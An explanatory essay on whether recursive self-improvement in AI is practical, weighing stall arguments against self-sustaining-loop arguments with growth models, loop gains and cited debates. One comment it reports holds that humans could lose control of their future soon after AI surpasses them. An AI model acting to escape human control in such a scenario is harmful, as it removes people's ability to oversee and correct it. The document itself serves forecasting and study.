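# Whether recursive self-improvement in AI is achievable in practice

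## What recursive self-improvement is, and three senses of "possible"

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build better ones still. Part of this already happens routinely. Anthropic's Claude models wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that entered the company's codebase as of May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, while people still chose most of the goals. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, October 2026), a paper from the research organisation RAND, found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. The dispute is about what happens as people do less of the work. Each improvement might speed up the next, or each further one might take so many resources that the process stalls.

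### Good's argument and the step he skipped

The idea goes back to I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

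Most of Good's argument is hard to fault. A machine that beats everyone at everything also beats everyone at designing machines, more or less by definition. But the explosion doesn't follow, because a machine that can design a better one might improve on itself only slightly, or only with a lot of work. Suppose the first successor is 10 per cent more intelligent than the original machine, the next improvement is 5 per cent, the one after that is 2.5 per cent, and the gains keep halving. Every machine designs a better one, as Good supposed, but the series never climbs more than about 21 per cent above its starting point.

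The shrinking percentages come from the philosopher David Chalmers. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) called the missing premise the proportionality thesis, which says that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis might fail because returns diminish, as in the example, because intelligence has an upper limit, or because more intelligent systems are not much better designers. Chalmers also pointed out that the argument depends on how intelligence is measured. For any measure on which it succeeds, there is almost certainly a rescaled measure (a logarithmic one, say) on which it fails. So an "explosion" has to be an explosion in something people would recognise as ability, not just in a number.

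Good discussed cost in an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a human baby at many times the expense. Going from there to a baby Newton would take only a "further small percentage increase in cost". People would educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Both the small increase in cost and the more economical successor were guesses. In a note, Good considered that very large brains might run into insuperable problems of organisation, but he found other explanations for why people are not cleverer more acceptable, such as the size of head a human body can carry. He thought it "odds on" that machine intelligence had no low ceiling, a much weaker claim than "unquestionably".

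### Physics, price and momentum

"Is RSI possible?" can mean at least three things: whether it is physically possible, whether anyone could afford to do it, and whether it would keep going by itself once started.

Nothing known in physics forbids recursive self-improvement. Human engineers are physical systems that already design AI systems better than the previous ones, and no known physical law limits that ability to brains. Physics does exclude the most extreme version. If AI systems doing research needed two years to double the speed of computers, and ran on those computers themselves, the next doubling would take one year, the one after that six months, and an infinite number of doublings would fit into four years. That would be a singularity in the mathematical sense, infinite growth in finite time, and as Chalmers noted, a finite supply of energy is enough to prevent it. He also thought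 it unlikely that human brains come anywhere near the physical limits. A process that eventually reached those limits could still produce an intelligence explosion in the looser sense, in which years of AI progress at the earlier pace are compressed into months or less.

Antimatter shows that something can be physically possible but wholly impractical to make in quantity. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, already makes it, but even if the laboratory's accelerators did nothing else, they would produce only about a billionth of a gram a year. One gram would take about a billion years. A gram of antimatter contains 25 million kilowatt-hours of energy, and making it takes roughly a billion times that much. At ten US cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost about 2.5 quadrillion dollars, some twenty times the world's annual economic output.

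RSI differs from antimatter in that its cost may change as the process runs. AI that makes research cheaper, or earns money, changes what the next round costs and who can pay for it. Whether anyone can afford RSI and whether it keeps going are therefore separate questions. A company might pay for one fully automated round of AI development and then find that the same gain costs ten times as much in the next. RSI would have happened, but it would still fade. Conversely, a loop that would sustain itself once running might cost more to start than anyone can raise.

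### One name for several things

Writers on AI use the term RSI for very different degrees of automation. In May 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* applied it to AI that helps speed up AI research, which covers a programmer using a coding assistant. In June, Anthropic reserved it for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy. The broadest definition is a technology that contributes to its own improvement, which includes hammers, since blacksmiths used them to make better hammers. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) write in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that this definition could fit almost any technology since the dawn of humanity.

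The research literature is no more consistent. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, sorted 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and found "self-improvement" applied to everything from a chatbot revising its own draft to systems that conduct AI research. Nearly all the papers concern what they call bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed outside standard and people audit the results. In the open-ended kind, the system also changes the standard or the process by which it improves. The writer Eryk Salvaggio is more sceptical, and in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) he asks what the "self" is, given that each loop relies on a particular automated signal in place of human judgement at a particular task. The question is fair, because in most of the cases that matter here a model helps to produce a different, later model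 rather than rewriting itself, and the chips and data come from elsewhere.

The broad meaning of RSI is workable as long as one always states how much of the work people still do. In full RSI, AI does all the work of creating its successors. Self-sustaining acceleration is a separate concept, in which AI progress keeps speeding up even if human staff, computing power and other outside inputs stop growing.

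People often treat these two as the same thing, as Good did in 1965. But full RSI could be slow. An entirely automated laboratory with a fixed stock of chips will improve its models by less each year if good ideas become harder to find faster than its AI researchers get better at finding them. Progress could also accelerate while a fixed number of human researchers went on choosing the problems and AI did a growing amount of everything else, as long as the humans' choices did not hold up the work. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark told Axios that he saw a more than 60 per cent chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028. He was forecasting something close to full RSI, which does not by itself imply an explosion.

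### What AI progress is made from

A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers, which a computer adjusts step by step until the model performs well on its training material. The most visible input is training compute, the number of operations this adjustment takes. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010.

Algorithms, the methods of building and training the model, also matter. Researchers measure them by algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when reaching the same level of capability takes half as much training compute. OpenAI released the language model GPT-2 in 2019, and by 2026 better methods had cut the compute needed to train a model that predicts text equally well by a factor of about 700. Training also requires data, which consists of text, code and, increasingly, exercises designed so that a computer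 can check the answers.

Better algorithms come from research, which requires both labour and experiments that use a lot of compute. By one estimate, about 90 per cent of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into experiments and other runs that did not directly shape a released model, and only about 10 per cent went into final training runs. AI researchers would also need inference compute, the computing power used to run a trained model. Replacing every human researcher with AI would therefore relieve a shortage of labour but would not reduce the need for chips, and might increase it. Much of the argument about RSI is over whether experimental compute is a bottleneck, meaning an input that limits progress however plentiful the others become.

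### Three loops and their strength

AI can feed back into these ingredients in three ways. In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms, which produce better AI on the same chips. AI can also design better chips, which perform more operations per dollar or unit of energy. And AI can earn money that buys more chips and the power to run them. The software loop is the fastest, because a laboratory can adopt a new training method about as fast as it can change and test its code. A new chip has to be manufactured, and factories and power stations take years to build. This is why expectations of a sudden explosion rest mostly on the software loop.

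Whether a loop sustains itself depends on how strongly each link responds to the one before. Economists express this as an elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in an input, with other inputs held fixed. The product of all the elasticities around the loop is the loop gain.

Suppose a feedback loop has two links. AI that is 1 per cent more capable adds 0.5 per cent to total research effort, and 1 per cent more research effort makes the next AI 1.5 per cent more capable. The loop gain is 0.5 times 1.5, or 0.75. An initial improvement of 1 per cent leads to further improvements of 0.75 per cent, then 0.56, then 0.42, and the series, including the initial improvement, adds up to about 4 per cent. If the more capable AI instead adds 0.8 per cent to research effort, the gain is 0.8 times 1.5, or 1.2. The same initial improvement then leads to further improvements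 of 1.2 per cent, then 1.44, and more than 6 on the tenth round. People working in a laboratory might find it hard to notice the difference between 0.5 and 0.8.

A gain below one is still useful. At 0.75, the loop roughly quadruples the effect of every outside push, such as a new data centre, but progress slows down if the pushes stop coming. Above one, the loop sustains its own acceleration. In a rough calculation from September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues put the real loop's gain below one, though apparently rising. They also stress that elasticities change. Software that already runs at half its maximum possible efficiency can improve only by a factor of two, so a loop's gain can rise above one for a while and then drop back.

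The gain determines whether a loop grows, but the speed also depends on the delays. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who popularised the term RSI, offered the reactor as a simple case of the arithmetic, not as evidence about AI. Each neutron in the pile led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. It rose that slowly only because a small fraction of the neutrons emerged late. If the immediate neutrons alone had produced a gain of 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Similarly, a gain slightly above one could look like brisk economic growth if the loop runs through chip factories, while the same gain in software could produce growth too fast for anyone to follow.

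There are three positions in the debate. The first is that each gain in AI will be so much harder to achieve than the last that recursive self-improvement stalls, whether humans or AI do the research. The second is that research into better AI adds enough new research ability to keep the process going. The third is that AI will outperform the best human experts in nearly all fields well before it can create its successors without human help.

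The stalling view and the self-sustaining view contradict each other about the loop gain. The view that superhuman AI comes early is about the order of events, so it is compatible with either. But because AI research is one of the fields in question, this view can be right only if AI research is among the last fields in which AI surpasses humans, or if AI can outperform the best human researchers and still need them.

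## The case that rising costs stop the loop

People who expect recursive self-improvement to stall argue that each gain takes more resources than the last, and that the added ability isn't enough to make up the difference. They can still accept that AI is capable, that something could be much more intelligent than a human, and even that AI will one day design all of its own successors. Similarly, an object approaching the speed of light needs more and more energy for each equal increase in speed.

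### The light-speed analogy

An object with mass can in principle reach any speed below that of light, but it cannot reach the speed of light because that would take infinite energy. At speed v, an object of mass m has kinetic energy (γ − 1)mc², where c is the speed of light and γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²). At everyday speeds this is almost exactly ½mv². As v approaches c, the expression under the square root approaches zero, so γ and the kinetic energy grow without limit.

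| Speed | Kinetic energy, in units of mc² | Energy added since the row above | Speed added since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9c | 1.3 | 1.3 (from rest) | 0.9c |
| 0.99c | 6.1 | 4.8 | 0.09c |
| 0.999c | 21 | 15 | 0.009c |
| 0.9999c | 70 | 48 | 0.0009c |

Each added nine takes roughly three times as much energy as the one before and adds only a tenth as much speed. The energy needed for a given amount of extra speed therefore rises about thirtyfold from one row to the next.

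In December 2023, Kelly Anderson wondered on a mailing list for futurists whether intellectual progress meets growing resistance, as an object does when it accelerates toward the speed of light (quoted in Resch, 2023, *Limiting factor to the Intelligence Singularity?*). Anderson suggested team size as the cause. Eli Whitney invented the cotton gin more or less alone, whereas a particle collider or a rocket requires many scientists and engineers. Anderson acknowledged a weakness in the comparison, since intelligence has no known limit equivalent to the speed of light. Jason Resch replied that physics limits how fast a computer can run and how densely it can store memory, and that these limits imply some bound on intelligence.

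### Three ways for costs to rise

The analogy treats a maximum and a need for great effort as the same thing, but progress can require great effort even when there is no maximum. To see the difference, suppose an AI spends all its effort on research into better AI and, for now, that an AI twice as capable does twice as much research in a year.

In the light-speed case, capability has a ceiling, and the research needed to approach it grows without limit. Because capability stays below the ceiling, the amount of research the AI can do in a year is also limited. That amount becomes nearly fixed, while further gains require more and more research. The loop never quite stops. When an object is close to light speed, doubling its energy cuts the remaining gap to about a quarter, and an AI in the same position could keep closing its gap forever without anyone noticing much difference.

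A geometric series does the same thing in separate rounds. If the first round of self-improvement adds 1 unit of capability and every later round adds 80 per cent of what the previous one added, the gains are 1, 0.8, 0.64, 0.512 and so on. They total about 4.5 after ten rounds and never exceed 1/(1 − 0.8), or 5, however many rounds follow. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, makes each gain half the previous one, as Chalmers did, which caps the AI at double its original intelligence. Even Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, a reply to Walsh, expected the "low-hanging fruit" to go first and later improvements to be rarer and smaller.

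Even if intelligence has no ceiling, the resources needed to raise it can also grow exponentially. Each step of the same size then takes a fixed multiple of the resources used for the step before, say twice as much. A forum post, *intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data*, proposes this relation for AI. Another, *Why the technological singularity by AGI may never happen*, describes a hypothetical machine with an intelligence of 200 points that runs on one kilowatt and might need ten times the power for a few more points. If each point takes twice the effort of the previous one and research speed rises only in proportion to the score, an AI going from 20 points to 21 needs twice as much effort as for the previous point but works only about 5 per cent faster. Each point therefore takes nearly twice as long as the last, and the loop becomes very slow.

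Under a power law, which is milder, doubling capability multiplies the total research needed by the same factor, however capable the AI already is. If that factor is four, and an AI twice as capable does research twice as fast, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before and capability rises in a straight line. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) gets the same result from a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) helped popularize the idea of an intelligence explosion. In Bostrom's model, the speed of improvement is the design effort divided by "recalcitrance", the effort needed to add one more unit of intelligence. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, a possibility Bostrom had left out, it cancels the growth in design effort, and intelligence grows by roughly the same amount every year. *Don't Fear the Reaper* presents this as a reason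 to take recalcitrance seriously, but says it is not a decisive argument against an explosion.

If doubling capability only doubles the total research needed, the doublings arrive at regular intervals, which is exponential growth. Exponential growth can still be slow. Princeton University's centre for technology policy (CITP) gives the example of a savings account at 1 per cent interest, which grows exponentially without making its owner unimaginably rich.

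All of these results depend on research rising in proportion to capability. If each extra point still requires twice as much research as the last but triples the research the AI can do in a year, each point takes two thirds as long as the one before. The loop then accelerates even though the research required rises exponentially. The same can happen with a power law. Only a ceiling on research ability stops the loop regardless of the other numbers, so the analogy is strongest if intelligence has something like a speed of light.

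### Whether intelligence has a speed of light

Nobody knows a maximum for intelligence, or even what units would measure it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical paper from the research organisation Forethought, lists several candidate limits. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, could lose a lopsided game and might fail to predict a chaotic system. Tighter limits could come from the matter and energy available in one solar system, the capabilities of silicon chips, what any neural network can do with a given amount of compute, and what the available training data contain.

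Unlike the speed of light, some of these ceilings may be avoidable, because an AI that had exhausted neural networks might find a different kind of algorithm. It might also fail to find one, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* allows that self-improvement could stall early because of limitations in the AI that started it. Even then, people or a different AI could start again with another approach.

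The height of the ceiling matters as much as its existence. At 1 per cent of the speed of light, relativity adds less than a hundredth of one per cent to the energy needed. The analogy supports the argument only if AI is already close to its limit, at the equivalent of about 0.9c. In the discussion under *Why the technological singularity by AGI may never happen*, its author suggested that intelligence might level off at an IQ of 210, just above the human range. Others answered that evolution selected for many traits besides intelligence, so people are unlikely to be near the limit. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that better software alone could make the available compute go about 13 orders of magnitude further.

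That factor of ten trillion supports the optimists less than it seems to, because if intelligence grows as the logarithm of compute, it amounts to only 13 equal steps, each requiring ten times as much compute as the last. So someone can reject the light-speed ceiling and still expect a stall, and the better arguments for a stall don't depend on a ceiling.

### How much growth, and for how long

The philosopher David Thorstad makes the fullest case of this kind in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He disputes the claim that the general intelligence of self-improving AI will grow at an accelerating rate until it exceeds the human level by orders of magnitude. He argues that the people who predict such an explosion have taken on a very large burden of proof and haven't met it, but he doesn't say that an explosion is physically impossible.

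The paper is persuasive largely because it works out how much growth that is. At 2 per cent a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. If it doubled every two years, it would take 20 years. One of Bostrom's scenarios is far more extreme, with intelligence doubling in 7.5 months, reaching a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months and becoming infinite at 18. Growth of this kind also has to last. A famous 1960 model, fitted to the accelerating growth of world population, implied that the population would be infinite by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the United Nations now projects that the population will level off at around 11 billion.

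Thorstad adds four more specific reasons for doubt. Good ideas become harder to find, a single bottleneck can hold up the whole process, physical resources run short, and intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. He compares the first to fishing in a deep pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught early and later ones take hours or weeks. Thorstad grants that the large stock of existing knowledge, one reason human research slows down, would hinder AI researchers less than people. But he regards the depletion of easy ideas as a property of the problem, so AI researchers would face it too.

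Thorstad also criticizes Chalmers's evidence for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers had argued that a small advantage in ability over an average person let Alan Turing design a computer, when the average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but unable to design a computer. The example therefore concerns design skill, which may not come with general intelligence. Walsh makes the related point that being good at a task is different from being good at improving one's ability to do it.

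Bostrom's model reaches infinity at 18 months only because it assumes that recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving a system, falls as intelligence rises. He supported this assumption by imagining that AI capacity doubles every 18 months under roughly constant design effort, in line with the history of computer chips. But according to the economic study that Thorstad cites, the chip industry kept its doublings going only by increasing its research effort by a factor of about eighteen, which suggests that recalcitrance rises.

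These criticisms are right that one observation about Turing can't support a claim about many rounds of self-improvement, and that Bostrom misread the chip industry. But they refute particular arguments for an explosion, and defenders have since adopted a claim that is easier to defend. *rebooting the singularity*, which announces a paper by Tom Davidson of Forethought and a co-author in reply to recent sceptics, describes the hypothesis as a period of rapid technological progress once AI can contribute to AI research. That description doesn't mention orders of magnitude of intelligence.

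A similar dispute appeared in the comments under *Summary*, a post condensing Thorstad's argument on the Effective Altruism Forum. One reader saw no reason why acceleration had to be "sustained", since humans would lose control of their future soon after they stopped being the most intelligent agents, perhaps within days. The reply was that a short burst would resemble population growth since 1800, which was impressive but hardly a break in history. Both positions can be right because they concern different events. Thorstad's argument is much stronger against a millionfold increase in intelligence than against a few years in which AI research runs ten times as fast as before.

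### The trouble with scales

Thorstad's last reason, that intelligence lags far behind computing power, looks like the most direct evidence for a stall. He cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear performance gains in computer chess, computer Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling. He also points out that the best chips went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

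But Chalmers's warning about rescaled measures applies here too, because whether progress is linear depends on how it is measured. Chess and Go programs get Elo ratings, which are logarithmic, so a gain of 400 points multiplies a player's odds against any fixed opponent by ten. A program that gains 400 points every decade is improving linearly in Elo and exponentially in its odds of winning. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* says that this ambiguity has confused the literature, and concludes that it is unclear whether progress in chess is best called linear or exponential. Thorstad invited his opponents to name a measure on which performance grows exponentially. The odds of winning are one, although nobody has shown that they are a better measure of intelligence than Elo.

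The light-speed analogy has the same problem. Time on a fast-moving ship runs slow by the factor γ, so the ship covers about 7 light years per year on board at 0.99c, about 22 at 0.999c, and about 71 at 0.9999c. Each of these steps takes about three times the energy and raises the speed measured from Earth by less than 1%, but it also takes the passengers about three times as far in a year of their lives. The distance they can cover in that year has no upper limit. If the purpose of the trip is to reach distant stars within a lifetime, the returns don't diminish.

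Recursive self-improvement depends on how much more research a better AI can do, and a small rise in its score might make a large difference to that. *intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* accepts that costs rise exponentially, but points out how useful it would be to have a better-than-even chance at a task on which most very smart people have less than a 5 per cent chance. Raising the chance of success from 5 to 50 per cent cuts the average number of attempts needed from twenty to two. The same post adds that there will always be harder tasks on which the improved AI has almost no chance, so the advantage needn't carry over to the next round of improvement.

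The loop gain does not depend on the scale used to score an AI. Suppose that 1 per cent more research raises an AI's score by 0.5 per cent, and that a 1 per cent higher score lets it do 3 per cent more research. The first figure looks like severe diminishing returns. If the score is replaced by its square, 1 per cent more research raises it by 1 per cent, and the diminishing returns disappear. But a 1 per cent higher score now brings only 1.5 per cent more research. The product of the two figures is 1.5 on either scale, because squaring the score doubles the first and halves the second.

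Evidence about one link therefore can't settle whether the loop stalls. Thompson and colleagues measured how computing power affects performance, but their survey didn't cover how better performance affects AI research. Thorstad can fairly ask his opponents for an estimate of that second effect, but anyone who confidently predicts a stall needs one too.

Even a good measurement of the whole loop would cover only the present. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a value above one over some stretch is evidence for an explosion and a value below one is evidence against it, but neither is conclusive, because later growth can be strong or weak enough to reverse the result. Whether the value is rising or falling may be more informative than its level. This problem of extrapolating from the present is the general form of Thorstad's complaint about the Turing example, and it applies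 equally to anyone who assumes that diminishing returns measured today will continue forever.

### Harder discoveries, more researchers

Rising difficulty slows the loop only if difficulty grows faster than the amount of research the AI can do per month. Suppose that each improvement takes three times as much research as the last one, but also lets the AI do four times as much research per month. If the first improvement takes 12 months, the second takes 9, the third just under 7 and the fourth about 5. If the difficulty still triples but the AI does only twice as much research per month after each improvement, the times are 12, 18, 27 and then more than 40 months.

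*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) proves a general version of this for an economic model of AI research in which each improvement requires more research than the last. A quantity called r* combines the difficulty of finding new ideas with the speed at which better technology expands research capacity. With outside inputs fixed, progress still accelerates without end if and only if r* exceeds one. If r* equals one, growth settles to a steady rate.

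On his blog, Thorstad wrote that if each doubling of intelligence is harder than the last, the doublings will steadily slow down, even with AI doing all the research. A commenter under *Summary* replied that this doesn't follow, because the research done by AI may grow faster than the difficulty. Thorstad seems to have overlooked this possibility on his blog, though not in the paper.

The geometric series has the same gap. Its ratio of 0.8 is a loop gain, and choosing a value below 1 assumes that the loop stalls. The conclusion follows from that assumption, but nothing in the series justifies it, and someone who expects an explosion could just as easily choose 1.2.

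### Complexity and friction

Anyone arguing for a ratio below one has to explain what would hold AI research back. In their 2011 article *The Singularity Isn't Near*, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and Mark Greaves proposed a "complexity brake", meaning that the more science learns about intelligence, the harder each further advance becomes. They were answering the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had predicted a singularity by 2045. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that getting the software would require people to understand the brain in detail, duplicate a brain or create something equivalent from scratch. In their view, researchers had barely begun to understand the brain, so a detailed understanding by 2045 would require a massive acceleration of science. They accepted that a singularity might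 happen one day but thought it would be "a very long time coming", as quoted in *Existential risk from AI*.

Only part of this argument still holds. Developers built language models from scratch, without a detailed theory of the brain, and the models produce fluent text and working code. Slow progress in neuroscience is therefore weak evidence about how fast AI will improve. The more general concern that problems might get harder faster than the systems working on them improve remains. Walsh repeats it and notes that some people think this effect is slowing theoretical physics.

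In *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, 2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert applies the idea to how companies build language models today. He accepts that models have become central to their own development and expects rapid progress. But he thinks an explosion would require three things: a closed loop in which models produce better models, bigger improvements from each model than from the last, and no loss of efficiency. He expects friction to prevent all three, and calls the result "lossy self-improvement".

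Lambert's main worry is that AI can automate only a narrow kind of research. AI agents are good at reducing a single number, such as a model's error on a test set. But a model with a lower error isn't always more useful to people, and the best researchers make many ideas work together under many measures at once. Lambert says more than 90 per cent of the difficulty of refining a trained model lies in the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance, particularly when the model must not get worse at other things. He remembers earlier enthusiasm, between 2017 and 2022, for software that would search for better model designs automatically, but it never changed his job.

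Lambert also doubts that many AI agents are worth much more than a few. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents working on separate parts of a problem. Some people can make use of 30 or 40, but hardly anyone could think up 300 or 400 useful tasks a day. Copies of one model also tend to propose similar solutions. If AI took over the supervision, Lambert expects it would soon run into the same difficulty. He adds that people inside a company fight over who gets billions of dollars' worth of compute, though he considers this a minor drag on the rate of improvement.

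Lambert knows the work, and his reports give the complexity brake a concrete mechanism it previously lacked. They are also judgements about what models can't yet do. The first friction would weaken if AI learned to balance many measures at once. Lambert gives reasons to think this is very hard, but no argument that it is impossible. Nobody can check his forecast that progress will look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight without a specified scale.

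Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design, describes how such bottlenecks limit speed. Lambert cites it, and Thorstad uses it without naming it. If nine tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the remaining tenth takes as long as before, the whole process runs only ten times as fast. So if some part of AI research could never be sped up, research as a whole could not accelerate forever, however much intelligence was applied to the rest.

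Even if rising costs eventually stop the loop, a very fast period could come first. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that a constant tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of human-pace progress each year, for as long as there was progress left to make. If half the work could not be sped up, the overall speed-up could never exceed twofold. So how much of the work cannot be sped up, and how soon it limits progress, matter more than whether a bottleneck exists. Lambert does not expect a take-off, but he thinks AI could soon replace most people who work remotely.

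## The case that the loop can sustain itself

Most people who expect the loop to sustain itself agree that good ideas get harder to find. They think the research workforce can grow faster than the difficulty does, because a company can copy an AI researcher. A human researcher takes more than twenty years to raise and train. Once one AI system can do a researcher's job, a second needs only the chips to run on, and if each copy needs less compute, the same chips can run more of them.

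### A workforce of copies

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate how large this workforce could be in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* The paper's 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. AI models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and OpenAI alone has enough inference compute to produce about ten trillion of them a day. In a test of AI research skills, models wrote an average of about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which the paper counts as one researcher's working day. At that rate, OpenAI's compute could match the daily work of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the number of tokens is wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. According to a summary of the same name by GovAI, the research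 organisation where the lead author works, only thousands of people now do this research at the leading companies.

The estimate assumes that an expert-level AI would cost about as much to run as today's systems. The models in the test were not expert researchers, and an expert one might have to think for much longer. But even if it needed a thousand times as many tokens, OpenAI could run 20,000 copies. It is harder to say how much so many researchers would achieve. They might duplicate much of each other's work, and they would use up the easy ideas sooner.

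### The growth equation

Economists have a standard model of research that covers both problems. Charles Jones published it in 1995 to explain economic growth:

dA/dt = δL^λA^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, dA/dt is how fast it rises, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for each researcher's productivity.

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, doubling the pace takes four times as many researchers, because they duplicate each other's work or spend time coordinating.

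The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β were 0, a fixed number of researchers would make technology grow by the same percentage every year. With any β above 0, their percentage growth slows over time. When β is 1, for example, technology grows by the same amount every year, say from 100 to 110, 120 and 130. In Jones's model, technology keeps growing exponentially only because the population, and with it the number of researchers, keeps growing.

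Human population growth is a rough historical precedent for a faster loop. As the philosopher Toby Ord recounts in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the economist Michael Kremer found in 1993 that over the last million years the human population had tended to grow faster the larger it was. More people had more ideas, which improved technology, and better technology could feed more people. That loop weakened once better technology stopped leading to more people. Copying AI systems that do research would restore it, and the loop would run faster because copies don't take years to grow up.

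To put this into the equation, let A stand for the efficiency of AI, meaning how many AI researchers a unit of compute can run, and let C be the amount of compute. If AI does all the research, the number of researchers is

L = C·A

Replacing L in Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δC^λA^(1+λ−β)

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, δC^λA^(λ−β). The argument is about what software can do by itself, so compute C stays fixed, and the exponent λ − β determines how the growth rate changes as A rises. If λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises. If β is greater, it falls, and if the two are equal, it stays constant and growth is exponential.

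The same condition is often written as r = λ/β > 1, where r is the return to research, the number of doublings of efficiency that one doubling of research effort produces. (Ord uses r for the whole exponent 1 + λ − β, which exceeds one in exactly the same cases.) The ratio comes from Jones's equation, in which the growth rate is proportional to L^λ/A^β. Doubling L multiplies the numerator by 2^λ, and the growth rate returns to its original level once A^β has risen by the same factor, which takes λ/β doublings of A. Since each doubling of efficiency also doubles the AI workforce, r is the loop gain in this model.

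Suppose λ = 1, so that researchers never duplicate each other's work. Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), which is 2^0.2 if β is 0.8 and 2^(−0.25) if β is 1.25. The time to the next doubling is divided by the same factor, so doublings get shorter when β is 0.8 and longer when β is 1.25. The table gives times as multiples of the first doubling time.

| | β = 0.8 (r = 1.25) | β = 1.25 (r = 0.8) |
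|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling, compared with the one before | 0.87 | 1.19 |
| Length of the tenth doubling | 0.29 | 4.8 |
| Time for ten doublings, about a thousandfold gain | 5.8 | 25 |
| Time for all doublings, however many | 7.7 | no limit |

If the first doubling of efficiency takes six months, a thousandfold gain takes just under three years when β is 0.8 and about twelve years when β is 1.25. Both gains come without new chips, so even a loop that fades can change a great deal. The equation predicts a singularity only when β is 0.8, because each doubling then takes about 0.87 times as long as the one before, and infinitely many doublings fit into less than four years.

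Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field believes this last part. Chan and colleagues also say that r must eventually fall below one, because AI will run into computational and physical limits. Users of the model expect it to describe part of the way there, which could still cover a very large range of capability.

### More researchers or better ones

In this model the number of AI researchers grows, but they never become more intelligent. Ord points out that it therefore models an efficiency explosion, or more precisely a labour explosion, and that nobody has properly modelled an intelligence explosion. He says it can still serve as something of a lower bound, because at every stage the AI researchers could work on making AI more intelligent instead of cheaper to run. The best plan would presumably include some of both, and it can't do worse than working on efficiency alone.

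The lower bound holds only if AI can already do all of the research. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI points out that the usual model treats researchers as interchangeable, so enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli reasonably finds this implausible. The model is too optimistic if AI systems are still at the students' level, because adding more of them won't produce ideas that none of them can have. If they are already as good as Radford, further improvement might be worth more than any number of copies, which would make the model too cautious.

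Tadepalli therefore divides research into many tasks, all of which are needed to some extent, and lets AI improve either by becoming capable of more tasks or by doing more work per unit of compute on the tasks it already handles. Neither is enough alone. If AI only becomes more efficient, more and more copies work on the same tasks while the tasks left to people slow progress. If it only becomes more capable, the same compute has to cover more tasks, so each task gets less of it. For progress to keep accelerating, the return to research has to exceed one for both kinds of improvement. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency is more likely to fall short.

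This is a stricter test than r > 1, but it also weakens the argument from bottlenecks. Amdahl's law limits the speedup to tenfold when nine tenths of the work is automated, but only if no task can make up for a shortage of another. Tadepalli assumes that tasks can partly substitute for one another, and in his model the limit is about 370-fold. It rises with each further task that AI takes over. Research can therefore keep accelerating without becoming fully automatic, as long as the human share shrinks fast enough. The model leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training, so it addresses only a shortage of labour.

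Efficiency could also grow much faster than general intelligence. Much recent progress has come from training AI on problems whose answers a computer can check, and Ord doubts that unlimited compute would make current methods work in fields where nobody has a clear way to score answers. He also warns that some measures can go to infinity without anything extraordinary happening. For example, the average time between a system's mistakes becomes infinite when it stops making mistakes on a given set of tasks, even though it might still fail at harder ones.

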